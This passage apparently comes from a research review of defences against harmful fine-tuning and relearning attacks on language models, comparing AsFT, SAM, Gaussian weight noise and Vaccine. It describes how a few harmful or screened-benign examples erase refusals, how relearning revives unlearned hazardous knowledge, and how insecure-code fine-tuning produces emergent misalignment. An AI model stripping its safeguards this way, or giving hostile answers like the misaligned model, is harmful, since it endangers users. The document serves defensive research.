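| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.4 | 16.4 | 46.8 | 83.3% |
| Lisa (better version) | 2.4 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 79.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 20.0 | 81.0% |
| AsFT | 1.6 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 83.8% |

AsFT kept most refusals even when a fifth of the data were harmful, and it didn't reduce accuracy. The results are much weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning. With clean data, ordinary training left only 2.4% of answers unsafe, so no method had much damage to prevent. Training a model to sort news stories also seems to weaken refusals less than training it on Alpaca, which teaches it to carry out all kinds of instructions.

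AsFT may work by limiting how far fine-tuning moves the weights, rather than by picking out harmful directions. If the alignment direction is a single line in weight space, almost every update is nearly perpendicular to it. An update with a cosine of 0.01 to that line has 99.99% of its squared length in the perpendicular part, which AsFT penalises, so the penalty would act much like a limit on total distance. Comparing AsFT with an equally strong penalty on the whole update would settle this.

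The paper's angle measurements don't help much. Yang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.0006 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, compared with 0.0085 for random updates, and concluded that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular. But random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions should have a typical cosine of about 0.000012, roughly 700 times smaller than 0.0085. The random updates must therefore differ from ordinary Gaussian noise, which makes them a poor baseline.

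A developer could also repair a model after fine-tuning. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, found that the loss surface for harmful content around a model had much the same shape before and after fine-tuning. They infer that fine-tuning moves safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weights instead of erasing it. Their method uses curvature to find small weight changes that make harmful answers less likely without damaging the new skill. It reduced harmful answers in several model families, which suggests that much of the damage is reversible. However, a similar loss surface doesn't prove that the original refusals are still there.

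### Why harmful fine-tuning is harder to resist

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. The Llama-2 run took only five optimiser steps. Ten other examples contained nothing explicitly harmful and passed the automated checks, yet they raised the rates to as much as 87.3% and 72.1%, so screening the data is not a complete defence.

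Average-case flatness gives little protection against an attacker, who needs only one steep direction. An attacker can also exploit the slope of the loss. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely, so their loss is high and usually has a downhill direction. If the slope in that direction is 10 and the curvature is zero, moving the weights by 0.071 lowers the loss on harmful answers by 0.71, which doubles the typical probability of each harmful token. Gaussian noise doesn't penalise this slope, but SAM does if the developer applies it to a loss that measures the relevant behaviour.

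Someone who controls the fine-tuning can also train for longer. If a defence cut the relevant curvature to a quarter, the weights would have to move twice as far to raise the refusal loss by the same amount. At the same step length, an attack that took five steps would take ten. It would need more compute, but a determined attacker could still carry it out.

Chen and colleagues list protection against harmful fine-tuning among the benefits of a wider basin. They base this on the smoothing guarantee, which stops applying well before the end of even the ten-step harmful run. They accept that developers of current models will also need other safety techniques.

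### Does noise make unlearning last?

Unlearning gives the most direct test of Gaussian noise as a safety measure. A developer trains a model to do badly on a forget set of text containing the unwanted knowledge, while still doing well on a retain set of other text. The result is often fragile, because fine-tuning on a few examples from the forget set can bring the knowledge back. Researchers call this a relearning attack.

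Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treated the attack as a worst-case change to the weights. Their objective is

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_f(θ + δ) + λL_r(θ) ],

where L_f is low when the model has forgotten and L_r is low when it has kept its other abilities. The SAM step climbs along the gradient of L_f, which is also the direction an attacker would take to undo the forgetting. In effect, training rehearses one step of the attack every time it updates the weights. Fan and colleagues also tried replacing the maximum with an average over Gaussian noise, which is GO's objective applied to L_f.

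Fan and colleagues started with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, and a standard unlearning method called negative preference optimization (NPO). They tested the model on multiple-choice biology questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. They report one minus the accuracy, but the table below gives accuracy, so lower scores mean better unlearning. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

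| Unlearning method | Before attack | 20 examples | 40 examples | 60 examples | 20 examples, 3 passes | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 61% | 63% | 63% | 44% |
| With SAM | 26% | 30% | 50% | 55% | 41% | 42% |
| With Gaussian noise | 26% | 35% | 50% | 59% | 58% | 41% |
| With a curvature penalty | 25% | 38% | 56% | 57% | 48% | 43% |
| With a gradient penalty | 27% | 39% | 56% | 57% | 57% | 45% |
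| With weight averaging | 26% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 57% | 46% |

Noise helped in every attack, and with 40 examples it did as well as SAM. But its advantage over plain NPO shrank as the attack continued. After one pass through 20 examples, the noise-trained model scored 8 points lower than the plain one on the hazardous questions. After three passes, the gap was 5 points, while SAM's advantage over plain NPO had grown from 13 points to 22. Noise training also lowered general knowledge by 3 points, more than any other method in the table.

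SAM's penalty on the gradient may explain part of its lead, since an attacker follows that gradient. The penalty can't explain the whole lead, because the method that penalises the gradient explicitly did little better than noise after three passes. Protection from the curvature penalty lasted longer, so SAM may benefit from reducing both the gradient and the curvature.

Fan and colleagues also plotted the loss along two random Gaussian directions. All five additions to NPO made the loss surface smoother, but accuracy after three passes still ranged from 41% to 58%. Smoothness in random directions was therefore a weak predictor of how long the unlearning would last, as it was of forgetting in the dropout models.

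Fine-tuning on unrelated data can also revive removed knowledge. After one pass through 60 examples of news stories, mathematics problems or film reviews, the model trained with SAM kept more of its unlearning than the plain NPO model. For a developer who releases a model for ordinary fine-tuning, resistance to this kind of revival may matter more than resistance to the deliberate attack. Fan and colleagues did not include Gaussian noise in this test.

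SAM also strengthened two other unlearning methods. One of them, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), was still easier to reverse than NPO with SAM. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7 of the model, whereas an attacker can change every layer.

Fan and colleagues used a climb length of ρ = 0.01. SAM gave little protection at ρ = 0.001 and interfered with the unlearning at ρ = 0.1.

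These experiments support adding noise to the weights when computing a loss that measures the behaviour a developer wants to protect, but GO adds it when computing the loss on web text. Later safety training also moves the weights, and nobody has shown that a region made flat for web text is still flat for refusals afterwards.

### Perturbing activations with Vaccine

Vaccine, which Huang, Hu and Liu proposed in 2024, is a related defence that developers use during safety training. It perturbs the model's activations and trains the model to give safe answers anyway, so that those answers will stay stable when later fine-tuning shifts the activations. Fan and colleagues class it as activation smoothing.

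Vaccine's activation perturbations are related to weight noise. Changing a layer's weights by E adds Eh to its output for an input h, so for a single input, adding the right vector to the output has the same effect as any change to that layer's weights. Across many inputs the two differ, because one weight change affects all the outputs together, whereas Vaccine can perturb each one separately.

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues include Vaccine in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether perturbing activations protects refusals better than perturbing weights.

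### Does tolerance of weight changes extend to prompts?

Chen and colleagues argue that a model with a wide basin should also resist some changes to its input, because changing a token in the prompt can be equivalent to changing the model's weights. Suppose a prompt contains the token "hi" and someone replaces it with the same word preceded by a space, which is a different token. The model would receive exactly the same numbers if the prompt stayed as it was and the developer overwrote the embedding of "hi" with that of the other token in the embedding table, the part of the weights that stores each token's embedding.

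The smoothing guarantee then applies, with D, the combined distance between the old and new embeddings, in place of the tuning distance.

Very few substitutions are small enough for the guarantee to be useful. An embedding in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers, so if two embeddings differ by only 0.0001 in each, the distance D between them is about 0.006. With an average score of 0.9 under noise and σ = 0.003, that distance lowers the guaranteed score to 0.24. Chen and colleagues find small distances mainly between versions of a word with and without a leading space, and between some punctuation marks and special tokens. They acknowledge that only a small fraction of substitutions are this harmless.

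They call the analysis heuristic and restrict it to the first layer. It doesn't cover prompt changes that greatly alter the number of tokens or how the text is split into them, such as random capitalization. Treating a prompt change as a weight change also fails when a token appears twice and only one copy changes, because overwriting the token's embedding changes both copies. Many jailbreaks add text to a prompt, so the analysis doesn't cover them either.

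Chen and colleagues conversely suggest that a model which is fragile to weight changes must be open to jailbreaks. They argue that for any harmful change to the embedding table, some change to the input has the same effect. But the changed input may be a mixture of tokens that no one can type. They also conclude that larger models should be harder to jailbreak because their basins are wider, but they did not test this by attacking models of different sizes.

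Fan and colleagues provide better evidence for a link. They attacked their unlearned models by placing adversarial text before each question. Plain NPO lost much of its effect, while the versions trained with SAM and with Gaussian noise lost none. Since the attack added tokens, the embedding argument can't explain this result. They also found that plain NPO had barely changed the first few tokens of the model's answers, and that smoothing changed them more. Earlier research had linked such shallow changes to jailbreaks.

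This is the most encouraging result for noise as a safety measure, but it covers only removed knowledge, in one model and against one type of attack. Noise may not help against every prompt, because an attacker can design new prompts for the smoothed model.

### Does a narrow basin explain emergent misalignment?

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws began to give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. A model fine-tuned on secure code for the same prompts did not. They called this broad effect of narrow fine-tuning emergent misalignment.

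Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in the loss surface. They computed one gradient direction from the insecure code and another from the secure code, moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along each, and tested its refusals and general knowledge. General knowledge held up over a similar range in both directions, but refusals failed much sooner in the insecure direction. They argue that training on insecure code takes a model out of its safety basin but not its capability basin, so it becomes unsafe while staying competent.

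The plots fit that account, but they don't explain why learning to write flawed code should move the weights towards unsafe answers about other subjects, which is the most puzzling part. A narrower basin means that safety fails sooner in the insecure direction, and that is close to a restatement of what Betley and colleagues had observed.

The safety test is also a poor match for the effect. AdvBench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests, while the misaligned model volunteered dangerous advice in reply to ordinary questions, and a model could do either without the other. A gradient also describes only the first step of training. Real fine-tuning can change direction after that, and the plots don't show how far along the insecure direction a trained model would end up.

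Chen and colleagues made this comparison only for an ordinary model, so it gives no evidence that GO would prevent emergent misalignment. To test that, researchers could fine-tune an ordinary model and a noise-trained one on insecure code until both models had learned it equally well, then compare how they answer everyday questions.
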